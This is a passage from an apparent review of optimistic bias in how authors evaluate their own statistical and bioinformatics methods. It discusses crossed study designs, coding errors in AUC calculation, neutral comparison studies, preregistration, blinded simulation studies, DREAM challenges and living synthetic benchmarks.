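| Leukemia (Golub) | 72 | 2.5% | 4.7% |
| Leukemia (CLL) | 22 | 12.9% | 22.5% |
| Breast cancer (Wang) | 286 | 34.2% | 36.4% |
| Prostate cancer (Singh) | 102 | 7.8% | 13.6% |

The gap was widest on the smallest dataset, at 9.6 percentage points, or about two of the 22 patients. The chosen version beat its closest rival there by only 1.7 points, so the selection could easily explain its win. Its most impressive result was also on this dataset, where its error rate was 27 points lower than that of the support vector machine, a standard classifier. On the breast cancer data, the two were practically level. An author who reported only the 22 patients could have claimed a very large improvement over the support vector machine.

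Jelizarow and colleagues blame small samples and argue that the problem would disappear with hundreds of thousands of patients. They are right about versions that look best only by chance. But one version may also suit one disease better than another, and more patients wouldn't change that. Four datasets are too few to separate the two causes. A later study, *Over-optimism in unsupervised microbiome analysis*, gives some support to the chance explanation. The researchers picked the best-looking analyses of bacterial data and repeated them on fresh data. The results got worse, usually by less in larger samples, though the drop didn't shrink steadily. When they grouped bacteria, for instance, the drop was largest with 100 samples and smallest with 4,000, with no clear trend in between.

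Ullmann, Beer and colleagues (2022), in *Over-optimistic evaluation and reporting of novel cluster algorithms*, did something similar with Rock, an algorithm that sorts unlabeled points into groups. Beer is one of Rock's inventors. They scored each grouping by its agreement with the correct one, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. On a standard artificial dataset of two interlocking crescents, they used an optimization program to search for the number of points and the amount of noise that gave Rock the largest lead over the best of four rivals. After 100 steps, the program found a scenario in which Rock scored 0.79 and led by 0.36. With less noise, DBSCAN, a popular rival, won.

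Even in Rock's best scenario, its lead over DBSCAN depended on how Ullmann and colleagues ran DBSCAN. With settings from a rule of thumb, DBSCAN scored almost exactly 0. When they tuned both algorithms, DBSCAN scored 0.83 and Rock stayed at 0.79. Rock gained nothing from tuning because they had searched for the scenario using Rock's default setting, so the data already suited it. The 0.83 is optimistic, since they tuned DBSCAN using the correct groups, which someone with real data wouldn't have.

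They also found an example of selecting on random variation. DBSCAN was better on average in a low-noise scenario, but when they generated 100 datasets with different random seeds, Rock did just as well on some of them. An author who used only one seed might have got one of these datasets by chance and reported a tie in good faith.

People who use methods face the same temptation as people who invent them. *To Tweak or Not to Tweak* (Wünsch, Sauer and colleagues, 2024) describes how researchers searching for active groups of genes can try one setting after another until they get a result they like.

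### When tweaking a simulation is legitimate

Researchers can reply that they learn what a method does by changing a simulation and looking again. Jelizarow and colleagues accept that trial and error is an inherent part of developing a method, and that nobody expects authors to dwell on settings where every method does equally badly. Ullmann and colleagues see nothing wrong with looking for scenarios that suit a new algorithm, since no algorithm performs best everywhere. Sometimes a change is necessary, for example when most runs fail under the original data-generating mechanism. Pawel and Siepe also list slower exploration as a possible drawback of preregistration.

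This reply is largely correct, and it also applies to the preregistered AINET study, because somebody chose those 128 scenarios too and an average over them has no special authority. A hospital with 100 patients and 50 measurements needs to know which method works on data like its own, and a well-described favorable scenario is more useful for that than an average.

But the hospital has to be able to tell whether its data resemble the favorable scenario. It can count its events per variable before it chooses a method. It usually can't know in advance how many of the measurements matter or whether their effects are non-linear, so an advantage that depends on those conditions is much harder to use.

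Readers also need to see where the advantage ends. Ullmann and colleagues ask authors to report how they found their successful scenarios and how the algorithm does in others. This need not take much space. One of their own plots, which compares the scores of Rock and its four rivals on the two crescents at seven noise levels, shows that Rock beats the untuned rivals when the crescents are blurred and that DBSCAN beats Rock when they are sharp.

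## Four biology methods tested on each other's study designs

The AINET and Rock experiments simulated a researcher who arranges a test to suit a method. Nießl, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining the optimistic performance evaluation of newly proposed methods*, worked with published papers whose authors, as far as anyone knows, had no such intention. For each of two tasks in computational biology, they took two methods that had looked good in their own authors' papers and ran each on the other paper's study design. Three of the four methods did worse on the other paper's design.

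### The crossed design

| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Study design by A's authors | Already published | New result |
| Study design by B's authors | New result | Already published |

These are the four results needed to calculate how much a method benefits from being tested on its own authors' design. If that benefit is large enough, each method does best on its own authors' design. The same layout would suit interpretability testbeds.

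Nießl and colleagues couldn't simply subtract scores, because the papers on one of the tasks used different criteria, so they mostly looked at how each method ranked against its rivals in a given design. They hoped to learn why new methods, such as those for methylation data, outperform their rivals less often in other people's papers.

To qualify, a paper had to introduce a method and come with public R code that reproduced its results without errors. Most papers didn't qualify. Many authors had released their method but not the code for their comparison, and others had posted a dead link or left out files. Nießl and colleagues didn't ask authors for code because they didn't want the selection to depend on who replied. They stopped after finding two papers for each task. When they reran the code, the main conclusions of all four papers held up, although most of the numbers differed slightly.

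### Finding genes whose activity differs

The first pair of methods looks for genes that are more active in one group of samples than in another, for example in kidney than in liver. An active gene produces RNA, and a sequencing machine counts the RNA fragments that come from each gene. The result is a table of counts with a row for each gene and a column for each sample. A method has to rank the changed genes, those whose true activity differs between the groups, above the rest.

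The raw counts are misleading because the machine may read one sample twice as deeply as another, which doubles the counts for every gene. Most methods therefore start by dividing each sample's counts by a scaling factor. The usual ways of estimating this factor assume that few genes have changed, or that about as many went up as down. If 60% of genes are four times as active in kidney as in liver, the total count for kidney rises steeply, and a method that equalizes the totals will make the unchanged genes look less active in kidney.

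Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *A scaling-free minimum enclosing ball method to detect differentially expressed genes*, proposed SFMEB, which skips this step. It starts from a small set of genes already known to be unchanged. It applies a mathematical transformation φ to each gene's counts x and finds a small ball, with center c and radius R, that encloses most of the known genes. Every gene then gets the score

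score = ‖φ(x) − c‖² − R²

which is positive outside the ball. The higher the score, the more likely the gene has changed.

*Differential expression analysis using a model-based gene clustering algorithm for RNA-seq data* (Osabe, Shimizu and Kadota, 2021) describes MBCdeg, which sorts all genes into a few clusters, usually three: more active in the first group, more active in the second, and equally active in both. MBCdeg treats the cluster whose center is closest to "no difference" as the unchanged one, and ranks genes by how unlikely they are to belong to it. If it picks the wrong cluster, much of the ranking is reversed. Nießl and colleagues decided in advance to focus on MBCdeg2, the version Osabe and colleagues had found slightly more stable.

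Both papers scored methods by AUC, which here is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen changed gene above a randomly chosen unchanged one. An AUC below 0.5 is worse than guessing, and reversing such a ranking gives an AUC of 1 minus the original value.

The two papers tested the same task with the same score, but their simulated data had little in common.

| | SFMEB's design | MBCdeg's design |
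|---|---|---|
| Settings in the main paper | 15 | 24 |
| Simulation software | Two programs, neither of them TCC | TCC |
| Distribution of the counts | Poisson in 12 settings, negative binomial in 3 | Negative binomial |
| Samples per group | 1, 2, 5 or 8 | 3 |
| Genes | 15,000 to 29,800 | 10,000 |
| Size of the change | Fourfold or more | Exactly fourfold |
| Genes active in only one group | In 12 settings | None |
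| Two datasets with different settings mixed together | In 6 settings | Never |
| Genes with very low counts | Removed beforehand | Kept |
| Repetitions | 20 | 50 or 100 |
| Rivals | edgeR, DESeq or DESeq2, HTN, Library Size, NOISeq | edgeR, DESeq2, TCC |

### Best at home, often last away

SFMEB had the highest median AUC in 13 of the 15 settings that its authors designed. In MBCdeg's study design, SFMEB ranked below the other three methods in 17 of 24 settings. If the four methods were equally good, each would come last in about six of the 24.

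MBCdeg2 did well on its own authors' design when at most 45% of the genes had changed. Above that it sometimes failed badly, as Osabe and colleagues themselves reported. On SFMEB's design, it came last in 10 of 15 settings and second in four of the other five.

SFMEB's median AUC stayed at about 0.65 across the 24 settings of MBCdeg's design, lower than anywhere in its own design, where the minimum was 0.72. The other methods' scores varied much more. SFMEB clearly beat them in five settings because their scores fell. All five settings had a high proportion of changed genes, mostly changed in the same direction, which makes a scaling factor hardest to estimate.

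Nießl and colleagues also swapped the data and the rivals separately. For both methods, the ranks depended mainly on whose data they used. Swapping the rivals made little difference, but both papers included versions of edgeR and DESeq, so that swap was small. The choice of rivals can still matter, because removing the elastic net from the AINET study hid the only comparison that showed AINET added nothing.

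The two papers' settings explain much of the result. Osabe and colleagues recommend MBCdeg for data in which fewer than half of the genes have changed. Zhou and colleagues specified that more than half had changed in 13 of their 15 settings, counting genes active in only one group, so they tested MBCdeg2 mostly outside its recommended range. Its AUC was extremely low in four of the settings, apparently because it had picked the wrong cluster, and in all four at least 60% of the genes had changed.

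Zhou and colleagues had also published warnings about their method, SFMEB. They report that when equal numbers of genes go up and down in expression, SFMEB does slightly worse than its rivals on data that need only one scaling factor. They also call it insensitive when few genes have changed and each group has only one sample. But these warnings come late in a paper whose abstract describes good performance "in a wide range of settings".

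Which design is closer to real data depends on the experiment. Osabe and colleagues compared cells from 40 women and 29 men, and their method classified at most 9% of genes as changed. They also cite real data in which about 60% had changed. Zhou and colleagues write that most genes in their real datasets seem unchanged, yet they set a majority to change in most of their simulations. A researcher who expects few changes should therefore give more weight to SFMEB's results on MBCdeg's design than to its 13 wins on its own design.

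### A coding error that helped the rivals

While reproducing the SFMEB paper, Nießl and colleagues found a mistake in how Zhou and colleagues had computed the AUC. The calculation depends on whether a high score marks a gene as "changed" or "unchanged". Unless the user specifies this, the R package that Zhou and colleagues used chooses the direction by comparing the median scores of the changed and unchanged genes. If a method ranks genes worse than chance, with a true AUC of 0.3, the package can reverse the direction and report 0.7.

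The mistake can only raise an AUC, and it raised only the rivals' AUCs. With the correct values, SFMEB beat the rivals by a wider margin than Zhou and colleagues had claimed. Anyone trying to make SFMEB look good would have wanted to find this error, but SFMEB was already winning, so they had little reason to check the rivals' scores.

They were also less careful with the rivals, which may have favored SFMEB. They ran edgeR in its usual form in only 3 of the 15 settings. In the 6 settings with one sample per group, where standard edgeR doesn't run, they substituted a simple test that isn't among the edgeR manual's suggestions for such data. They labeled two different programs, DESeq and DESeq2, as DESeq. These choices probably didn't decide the outcome, since swapping in the other paper's rivals barely changed SFMEB's ranks.

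### Sorting cancer patients into subtypes

The second pair of methods sorts patients with the same cancer into subtypes, using gene activity, DNA methylation and small RNA molecules called microRNAs. The data are real and nobody knows the correct subtypes, so the authors tested whether the groups a method found differed in survival, reasoning that real subtypes often have different prognoses.

PINSPlus easily beat its three rivals in its authors' design, finding groups with significantly different survival in 25 of 34 datasets. The best rival did so in 12. In NEMO's design, PINSPlus ranked in the middle or lower among eight methods. It was one of the three worst by the number of datasets with significant survival differences, sixth by the average strength of those differences, and fourth by the average number of clinical traits, such as age at diagnosis, that differed between its groups.

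Nießl and colleagues conclude that this drop comes mainly from preprocessing, the cleaning and selection of data before any method runs. The choice of cancers can't explain it, because both papers used data from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large public collection, and all ten of NEMO's cancer types are among PINSPlus's 34. With its own authors' version of the data, PINSPlus found significant survival differences in nine of those ten. For colon cancer, both versions have 220 patients, but PINSPlus's authors kept 374,946 methylation measurements per patient, while NEMO's authors kept the 5,000 that varied most. For one type of lung cancer, PINSPlus's version has 110 patients and NEMO's has 341.

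The papers may also have used different releases of the data, so preprocessing is probably not the whole explanation. Still, PINSPlus ranked first on survival whenever Nießl and colleagues used its data, whichever rivals and criteria they chose, and was among the worst whenever they used NEMO's data. This example shows how much authors can still change before the comparison starts, even with a fixed public dataset, which seems to leave them less freedom than a simulation.

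NEMO kept its lead over the three competing methods in PINSPlus's study design, finding significant survival differences in 16 of the 34 datasets. PINSPlus itself found them in 25. Nießl and colleagues also tried all eight combinations of the two papers' datasets, competing methods and evaluation criteria. In six of them, NEMO ranked first or second on every criterion.

Rappoport and Shamir, who developed NEMO, had less freedom to adjust their test than the other developers. A year earlier they had published a comparison of existing methods, which they intended as neutral, and they evaluated NEMO by adding it to that comparison. They had therefore already fixed the datasets, rivals and main criteria, which Nießl and colleagues liken to preregistration. NEMO's win was modest, as two rivals tied with it on one criterion and one of them beat it on another.

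This fits the idea that a test fixed in advance gives more reliable results, but NEMO may also just be a good method. Rappoport and Shamir could still have tuned NEMO to datasets they already knew, though its results on PINSPlus's data suggest they didn't do so much. The crossed experiment slightly favored NEMO because Nießl and colleagues couldn't run two of its original rivals, one of which had beaten it on a criterion in the original paper.

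### Favorable tests, unfamiliar methods and different purposes

Nießl and colleagues discuss several reasons why a method may do worse when other people test it. Its authors may have chosen a study design that suits it, or adjusted the method until it did well on their design. Nießl and colleagues don't assume that any of the four teams did this to make a method look better than it is, but they can't rule it out.

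Osabe and colleagues acknowledge that giving every changed gene exactly a fourfold change is "favorable when using MBCdeg", since all genes that go up in a group then share one pattern. In supplementary simulations with changes of varying size, MBCdeg still beat its rivals when 25% of the genes had changed, but it did not do as well when only 5% had. They also used the simulator from TCC, which coauthors Shimizu and Kadota had helped to create. They had a good reason to use it, since TCC is also one of the rivals and they expected its simulator to favor it. But the results don't show how MBCdeg performs on other people's simulated data, and Osabe and colleagues called for tests on other simulators.

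The group's next two papers both cite the crossed experiment but include no such tests. Makino, Shimizu and Kadota (2023), in *Enhanced clustering-based differential expression analysis method for RNA-seq data*, changed the scaling step and reported better results on the same simulator. Ichikawa and Kadota (2024), in *MBCdeg4*, changed it again and reported more good results from the same kind of test. They then explain that the new version gives the clustering software the wrong kind of scaling factor, which they call "an erroneous approach". In the hardest settings, the usual factors fail so badly that factors that adjust in the opposite direction do better. Relying on this in real data would be risky, and Ichikawa and Kadota themselves advise using MBCdeg2 when fewer than half of the genes have changed.

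The crossed experiment's first author, Christina Nießl, now publishes as Christina Sauer. Sauer (2025) discusses the preprint by Makino and colleagues in *Optimistic bias in the evaluation of statistical methods*. In that preprint, they wrote that they had claimed high performance for MBCdeg because "a new method needs to have some merits" to get published. Sauer found that the remark is missing from the final version.

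Unequal expertise could produce a drop in performance even if every test were fair. Each method's authors chose its settings in the original paper, while Nießl and colleagues, who had little experience with the methods, chose them for the test on another paper's study design. They did so before seeing any results, mostly by copying the original papers. For example, PINSPlus's authors might have normalized NEMO's data before running their method, but Nießl and colleagues did not. They did try other numbers of clusters for MBCdeg in some settings, which didn't help. A drop caused by unequal expertise still matters to someone choosing a method, because most users aren't experts either.

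A method can also do worse because the second paper tests it on a task it wasn't designed for. Nießl and colleagues left out the clearest mismatches, such as cancer data with whole types of measurement missing, which NEMO can handle but PINSPlus can't. Other cases were harder to judge. Osabe and colleagues never say whether MBCdeg suits data with one sample per group or genes active in only one group, and both are common in SFMEB's study design.

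Different purposes are the best-supported explanation for the two gene methods' results, because each method did badly roughly where its own authors had said it would. But this explanation is hard to distinguish from a favorable study design. Zhou and colleagues may have built SFMEB for data with many changed genes and then tested it on such data, or they may have noticed that it did well there and put those settings in the main paper. Either would produce the same 15 settings. The PINSPlus result is harder to explain, because both papers had the same purpose and used the same cancers. Its sensitivity to preprocessing could come from a design that suited it or from settings that an expert would have changed.

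### How far four methods can take us

Three drops out of four are weak evidence of a general bias. If a new design were equally likely to raise or lower a method's rank, at least three of four methods would still drop about 31% of the time (5/16). The evidence is weaker still because all four methods started at or near the top in their own papers. A method in first place can't rise, so a new design will tend to lower its rank even if the original design wasn't biased toward it.

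The four papers also aren't typical, since nearly all the others failed the requirement for working code. Authors who publish everything may be more careful in other ways too, so the usual drop could be larger, but the experiment can't test this. Each method was also tested on only one other paper's study design. Nießl and colleagues expect every further design to give substantially different results, and they warn against using their results to judge any of the methods.

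The experiment does show that the same published method can rank first nearly always under one study design and last usually under another, even when both designs look reasonable and both sets of authors can justify their choices. The earlier demonstrations with AINET and Rock showed only that a researcher could produce such differences on purpose.

Measuring the bias in any one paper would take much more work. Sauer argues that several neutral teams would have to repeat the study, keeping its research question but making every other choice themselves. They would also need to know each method as well as the original authors did, but people who know a method that well often favor it.

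## Neutral studies, blinded comparisons and open challenges as remedies

Few new methods will get the repeated testing by several expert teams that Sauer describes. An easier response is to expect less of the paper that introduces a method. Lange, Wilcke and colleagues (2025), in *On "confirmatory" methodological research in statistics and related fields*, argue that the evaluation in such a paper is almost always exploratory. It can suggest that a method is promising but can't establish how good it is. Confirmatory research starts from a precise hypothesis, for instance that one method runs ten times faster than another on a certain kind of data, and tests it on data that weren't used to form it.

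Inventors are poorly placed to do confirmatory research on their own method. Nobody has tested it before, so they have little evidence from which to form a precise hypothesis. They also prefer it to its rivals and know it better. They have usually tried early versions on datasets or simulated scenarios that later appear in the paper, so the method is already fitted to its test. Lange and colleagues call this data leakage. It can happen even before any experiments are run, for example when an author who has read that a popular dataset contains many irrelevant measurements designs the method to cope with them.

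One survey covered 115 articles from two biostatistics journals, nearly all from 2023, that tested methods on simulated or real data. In 106 of them (92%), the authors tested a method that they proposed in the same article. Many authors described their results as expected, but only one article stated explicit hypotheses.

Authors can avoid most leakage by testing on data they have never used, and they can commit in advance to a rule under which their own method fails, as Yadav and Vijay did with CISO. But they will still prefer their own method and know it best, and those obstacles are harder to remove.

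Statisticians often compare the evaluation of new methods with drug testing. Early trials give a new drug to a few patients, and doctors wait for a large phase III trial before they rely on it. *A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences* illustrates the problem with imaginary medical journals that publish only the small early trials. On this view, a first paper on a method is an early trial, useful for finding methods that deserve more testing but misleading when its authors tell people which method to use. Relabeling the first paper as an early trial doesn't improve the evidence by itself, so somebody still has to run the later trial.

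### Neutral comparison studies

*A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences* sets three conditions for a neutral comparison study:

- The comparison is the main point of the article, so the article doesn't set out to introduce a new method.
- The authors are reasonably neutral.
- They choose the scoring criteria, methods and datasets in a rational way, for example by including only methods that at least three applied studies have used.

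Readers can check the first condition by looking at the article, and they can judge the authors' stated reasons for their choices. They can't check neutrality, which the 2013 article describes as "essentially a latent unobservable variable". Someone who published a rival method six months ago is probably less neutral than a consultant who has used several of the methods for years, but a list of publications doesn't show friendships, unfinished projects or habit.

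Neutral authors can also run a method badly. *Towards evidence-based computational statistics* (Boulesteix, Wilson and Hapfelmeier, 2017) gives the example of a team with a strong background in one type of classifier. The team may get better results from that classifier simply because its members are good at using it, and outsiders can't verify whether this has happened. *Essential guidelines for computational method benchmarking* (Weber, Saelens and colleagues, 2019) suggests that the team either be about equally familiar with all the methods or invite each method's authors to take part and report which of them declined.

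These two solutions measure different kinds of performance. A team that runs every method on its default settings, as Weber and colleagues did in several benchmarks, learns what an untrained user would get. Inviting the methods' authors to take part shows what each method can do when the people who know it best run it. A method could win one comparison and lose the other even if neither is biased.

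In a neutral benchmark from 2021, Herrmann and colleagues compared methods for predicting how long cancer patients survive. Earlier studies had disagreed about whether gene activity and other molecular data improve on ordinary clinical information, and the team wanted to find out. They fixed the datasets, the methods and much else before running anything. They reported results that researchers promoting a new method would have had little reason to publish. The molecular data were less useful than many researchers had claimed, and a standard regression model that used only clinical information was very competitive.

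Lange and colleagues, some of whom worked on this benchmark, nevertheless place it between exploratory and confirmatory research. The benchmark's team had to make some unplanned choices, and a follow-up study found that such choices could change the results considerably. An independent team later confirmed some of the findings with a slightly different design.

Many neutral studies are also too small. Boulesteix and colleagues calculate how many datasets it takes to detect a 3-point difference in error rate between two classifiers, if that difference typically varies from dataset to dataset with a standard deviation of 7 points. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, the number is roughly

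n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (7/3)² ≈ 43

Most of the neutral comparisons they found for such classifiers used between 2 and 11 datasets. With five datasets, the same formula gives a smallest detectable difference of almost 9 points, and the true figure is higher because the formula underestimates it for small samples. A neutral study of this size will often fail to separate two methods even when one is clearly better.

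### Preregistration and its limits

Preregistration is meant to prevent unplanned choices. Researchers deposit a time-stamped plan in a public registry before they collect or open the data, and readers can later compare the plan with the paper. Pawel and colleagues conceded that simulations weaken this protection. A researcher can quickly simulate 500 patients in secret before registering a plan, which isn't possible with a clinical trial of that size.

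Lange and colleagues propose a protocol in which authors would state which preliminary simulations they had already run, what they knew about the datasets, how neutral they were toward each method and what they would do if a method failed to produce an answer. Authors could still lie, but an honest author who had drifted into a favorable scenario would have to write down how it happened, and a reviewer could ask for a different scenario.

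A deeper objection to confirmatory testing of methods comes from Strobl and Leisch, cited by Lange and colleagues. They argue that it may be a mistake to ask which method is best for a given set of datasets, because it is so hard to define the population of datasets to which the answer should apply. A drug trial can recruit from the patients who will later take the drug, but nobody has a list of all the datasets that people will ever analyze. This is a good reason to keep hypotheses narrow, like the one about speed, but narrow hypotheses can still be tested.

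### Experts who cannot see the answer

Drug companies pay for many trials of their own drugs, but a trial can still be informative if neither the patients nor their doctors know who received the drug. Thiébaut, Perperouglou and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to a simulation study in *Methods for adjusting for covariate measurement error in flexible modelling*. Experts ran the methods they knew best, without access to the correct answers.

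The study dealt with inaccurate measurements. Suppose that the risk of death is lowest at a medium body weight and rises on both sides. If researchers measure weight with random error, they place many people at the wrong point on this curve, and the curve they estimate looks straighter than the true one. Four methods try to undo the damage:

- Regression calibration replaces each inaccurate measurement with a best guess based on it.
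- Multiple imputation fills in several plausible values instead of one.
- A Bayesian method models the true values, the errors and the outcomes together.
- SIMEX adds even more error on purpose, observes how the estimate changes and extrapolates back to zero error.

SIMEX corrects for measurement error by first adding more of it. In the study's first datasets, the variance of the error was half that of the true exposure. In an ordinary straight-line regression, this much error shrinks the estimated slope to 1/(1 + 0.5), or 67%, of its true value. Doubling the error variance shrinks the slope to 50% of its true value. SIMEX estimates the slope at several levels of added error, then extrapolates the trend back to zero error.

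Sixteen people worked in four teams. One team of four generated the data and scored the results. The other three teams wrote the code for SIMEX, for the Bayesian method, and for regression calibration and multiple imputation. These three teams came from different institutions than the organizers and didn't consult each other while writing their code.

| Stage | Data | Who ran the methods | What the methods teams didn't know |
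|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 datasets of 15,000 people each | The methods teams | The true curves, the distribution of the true exposure, the size of the error, the range that counted for the score, and which method was which in the first ranking |
| 2 | 150 further datasets | The organizers, with the teams' finished code | How the new data differed, until the organizers presented the results with the methods' names |
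| 3 | 10 repetitions of each of the 150 scenarios | The organizers | Little, since they had seen the results of stage 2 |

The organizers measured 250 people in each dataset twice, as a real study might, so the teams could estimate the size of the error. But the teams couldn't adjust their methods to the shape of the curve.

The organizers had expected the Bayesian method and multiple imputation to do best and SIMEX to do worst. In stage 1, SIMEX came first and multiple imputation second. Regression calibration and the Bayesian method did worse on average than no correction at all, partly because a correction that removes bias can also make the estimates more variable. The organizers weren't blinded to which method produced which results, but it is hard to see how their expectations could have produced a result that contradicted them.

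Thiébaut and colleagues acknowledge that five datasets are too few for a verdict on the methods, and they leave the results of the larger stages to another paper. Only one team ran each method, so SIMEX may have won because its two-person team was especially skilled. The organizers also changed the score after stage 1, from the average squared error to its logarithm, because a few very large errors dominated the average. The reason is sensible, but such a change is easier to trust when researchers make it before they see any results.

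The arrangement was harder to organize than an ordinary simulation study, and it made changes awkward. After the teams saw the results with names attached, some members worried that one of the curve-fitting techniques was a poor choice. The group added another in stage 3, but by then everyone knew the true curves. Thiébaut and colleagues concede that this weakens any claim that the added technique is better.

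Blinding also leaves the choice of scenarios to the organizers. They took their five curves from health research, such as the relation between body mass index and mortality, and some of the later variations came from a hunch that a particular method would do badly on them. Every method was tested on the same variations, but a different set of plausible curves might have produced a different ranking, as happened when Nießl and colleagues swapped the designs of published papers.

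### The DREAM challenges

Community challenges open the blinded test to anyone. Many follow the model of CASP, the Critical Assessment of protein Structure Prediction. Its organizers find proteins whose shapes laboratories have just measured but not yet published, and research groups submit their predictions before publication. The DREAM challenges (Dialogue for Reverse Engineering Assessments and Methods) brought this format to models of processes inside cells.

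One of them, held in 2008, asked teams to work out which genes control which others. Nobody knows the complete answer for a real cell, so the organizers used simulated data. *Towards a Rigorous Assessment of Systems Biology Models* (Prill, Marbach and colleagues, 2010) describes how they took 15 pieces of the known gene networks of a bacterium and of yeast, five each with 10, 50 and 100 genes. They simulated the activity of every gene, both normally and after deleting each gene in turn, and added random measurement noise.

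The teams had three months. For each network, they submitted a list of all possible connections, ranked by their confidence that each one existed. There are 90 possible connections among 10 genes and 9,900 among 100. The organizers scored the lists without knowing who had sent them and compared each score with those of 100,000 random lists.

Twenty-nine teams took part, and 26 of them did not do significantly better than chance on the 10-gene networks. The same was true of 14 of 27 teams on the 50-gene networks and 8 of 22 on the largest ones. A team from Yale came first at all three sizes.

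The count of failures is probably too high. Prill and colleagues combined each team's five p-values using their geometric mean, and random guessing would produce a geometric mean below 0.05 less than once in 1,000 attempts. Some of the 26 teams may therefore have had modest success. Even so, the results contrast strikingly with published papers, in which almost every new method wins.

The winner's success had a simple cause. Prill and colleagues found that they could nearly match the Yale team with one formula. To decide whether gene A controls gene B, they calculated

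z = (activity of B when A is missing − average activity of B) / standard deviation of B

and ranked the connections by the size of z. This would have placed second on the 10-gene networks, first on the 50-gene networks and joint first on the 100-gene networks. It worked so well because of how the organizers had built the simulation. Deleting a gene strongly changed the genes it controlled directly and had little effect on the rest, and the noise was the simple kind that the formula handles best.

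The organizers also ran a respected, unnamed algorithm that several prominent papers had described or used. It made no significant predictions, because it looks for genes whose activity rises and falls together, and the simulated data contained almost no such signal. They conclude that DREAM identifies "the best teams", not the best algorithms. Teams that had scored high on a similar challenge the year before didn't score high again when different people built the simulation and added noise.

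So a challenge can remove the developers' influence on the test and still give a result that depends on one simulator. Independent organizers can also make mistakes. In another challenge from the same year, the organizers misdescribed two of the four measurements that teams had to identify. None of the seven teams did significantly better than chance, and the error was discovered only after scoring, when participants questioned the scientist who had supplied the data.

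### What happens when the answers come out

A challenge is fair because entrants cannot adjust their methods to answers they have not seen. Once the organizers publish the answers, the challenge becomes an ordinary public dataset. Anyone can then try twenty versions of a method and publish only the one that beats the old winner. This recreates the self-assessment trap on a dataset that looks more credible because it came from a challenge.

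*Gene Expression Prediction by Soft Integration and the Elastic Net* (Gustafsson and Hörnquist, 2010) describes the method that won a DREAM challenge on predicting the activity of 50 yeast genes. Its predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.563 with the measured values, compared with 0.558 for the runner-up's. The runner-up later presented a stronger version, but only after the answers were public, so nobody can say whether it would have won. Gustafsson and Hörnquist list several changes that might improve their own method, but they resist the temptation to try them until the next round. The organizers already knew the networks and the noise when they tested their z formula, so it deserves the same caution.

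Boutros and colleagues describe how challenge organizers can divide their data into a training set with answers, a second set for a public leaderboard and a final test set kept hidden until the end. Teams can use the leaderboard to improve their methods, and the final set shows whether they only adapted to the leaderboard. If there isn't enough data for a separate final set, organizers can limit the number of submissions instead. These measures stop working once all the answers are public, so challenges need a steady supply of new data. This requires laboratories to hold back results they would rather publish. Teams also have to take part without grant funding for their time.

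### Living synthetic benchmarks

Simulations can generate new data indefinitely, which makes a permanent benchmark possible. In *Living Synthetic Benchmarks*, Bartoš, Pawel and Siepe (2025) want to separate the invention of methods from the design of the simulations that test them. A community would first collect its field's existing methods, data-generating mechanisms and scoring criteria, and run every method on every mechanism. Someone with a new method would then run it on the existing simulated data and add the results, while someone with a new data-generating mechanism would run all the existing methods on it. The mechanisms would be reviewed as contributions in their own right instead of being an afterthought in a paper about something else.

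Their prototype covers methods that correct for publication bias. A meta-analysis averages the results of many studies. If journals mostly print significant results, the average will be too high, and researchers have been proposing corrections for more than 40 years. They have tested these corrections in at least 25 major simulation studies, which together have over 26,000 citations. Most of these studies compared only a few of the available methods, on simulated data that the other studies didn't use.

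The prototype builds on a 2021 study by Hong and Reed, who ran the main methods on the simulations from four earlier papers. Bartoš and colleagues recreated the data, reran the methods and added two newer ones. One of these, p-uniform*, did consistently well on two of the four sets of simulations. It was erratic on the other two, apparently because some of the simulated meta-analyses contained few or no non-significant results, which the method needs. The other new method, WILS, was average at estimating the true effect, and its confidence intervals compared poorly on all four sets. A paper that introduced p-uniform* using only the first two sets would have made it look much more reliable.

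They also added new scoring criteria. One is the positive likelihood ratio, which shows how much a significant result should raise our confidence that an effect exists:

positive likelihood ratio = chance of a significant result if there is an effect / chance of one if there is none

If a method detects 80% of real effects but also "detects" 40% of nonexistent ones, the ratio of the two rates is only 2. This ratio was low on average for every method except RoBMA, because the others raised so many false alarms.

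František Bartoš discloses that he is one of RoBMA's inventors and notes that other researchers developed all the data-generating mechanisms. But Stanley and Doucouliagos, who helped develop one of the four sets of mechanisms, were his coauthors on a 2023 paper about RoBMA. That set dates from 2017, so they can't have built it to suit the later method. However, RoBMA's authors had already tested RoBMA on all four sets in 2023, so they knew this benchmark better than most people whose methods are in it.

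This case shows that someone who maintains a benchmark can still have a favorite method and decide what to measure. It doesn't show that the ratio is a bad criterion or that RoBMA doesn't deserve its result. Other researchers proposed the criterion, and the data and results are public, so critics can calculate whatever score they prefer.

Developers can also tune their methods to a permanent benchmark. Because the simulated data and the correct answers are public, they can try any number of versions in private and submit only the best. Fresh data from the same mechanisms would expose only methods that won by luck, not those tuned to the mechanisms, so the main protection is for other people to keep adding new mechanisms. The proposal doesn't stop developers from adding a mechanism that suits their own method, but every rival method would then run on it too, and reviewers would see it.

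The overall ranking is especially easy to distort. Suppose a benchmark has three sets of 50 scenarios each, and someone adds a fourth with 450. If the ranking averages over scenarios, the new set determines 75% of it. If it averages over sets, the new set's share falls to 25%, but the contributor could split the 450 scenarios into nine sets and get back to 75%. Bartoš and colleagues mention both dangers and advise against treating the top-ranked method as the best for every purpose. They think a benchmark is more useful for ruling out poor methods.

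The prototype is still maintained, and its software, *PublicationBiasBenchmark*, reached version 0.4.0 in 2026 (Bartoš, Pawel and colleagues, 2026). It runs every method on every set of simulations. Where the same people developed both a method and a set, it therefore has the scores needed to calculate an own-testbed advantage, both on their own simulations and on other people's. This may be its most useful feature for studying bias, though its makers don't emphasize it.

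### Evidence that the remedies work

The case for these remedies is mostly argument rather than evidence that they work. Lange and colleagues show how rarely authors state their hypotheses, but not that stating them makes conclusions more accurate. The living benchmark shows that one can be built. The measurement-error study had no unblinded comparison group, so nobody knows whether its experts would have reached a different ranking if they had seen the curves.

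CASP comes closest to showing that blinding changes results. Its first blinded round overturned the belief that protein structure prediction was nearly solved. The programs in that round were presumably no worse than those that had inspired the belief a decade earlier, so the most likely reason for the change is that the answers were hidden. But this is only one case, and the people who cite it, such as Boutros and colleagues, mostly organize challenges themselves.

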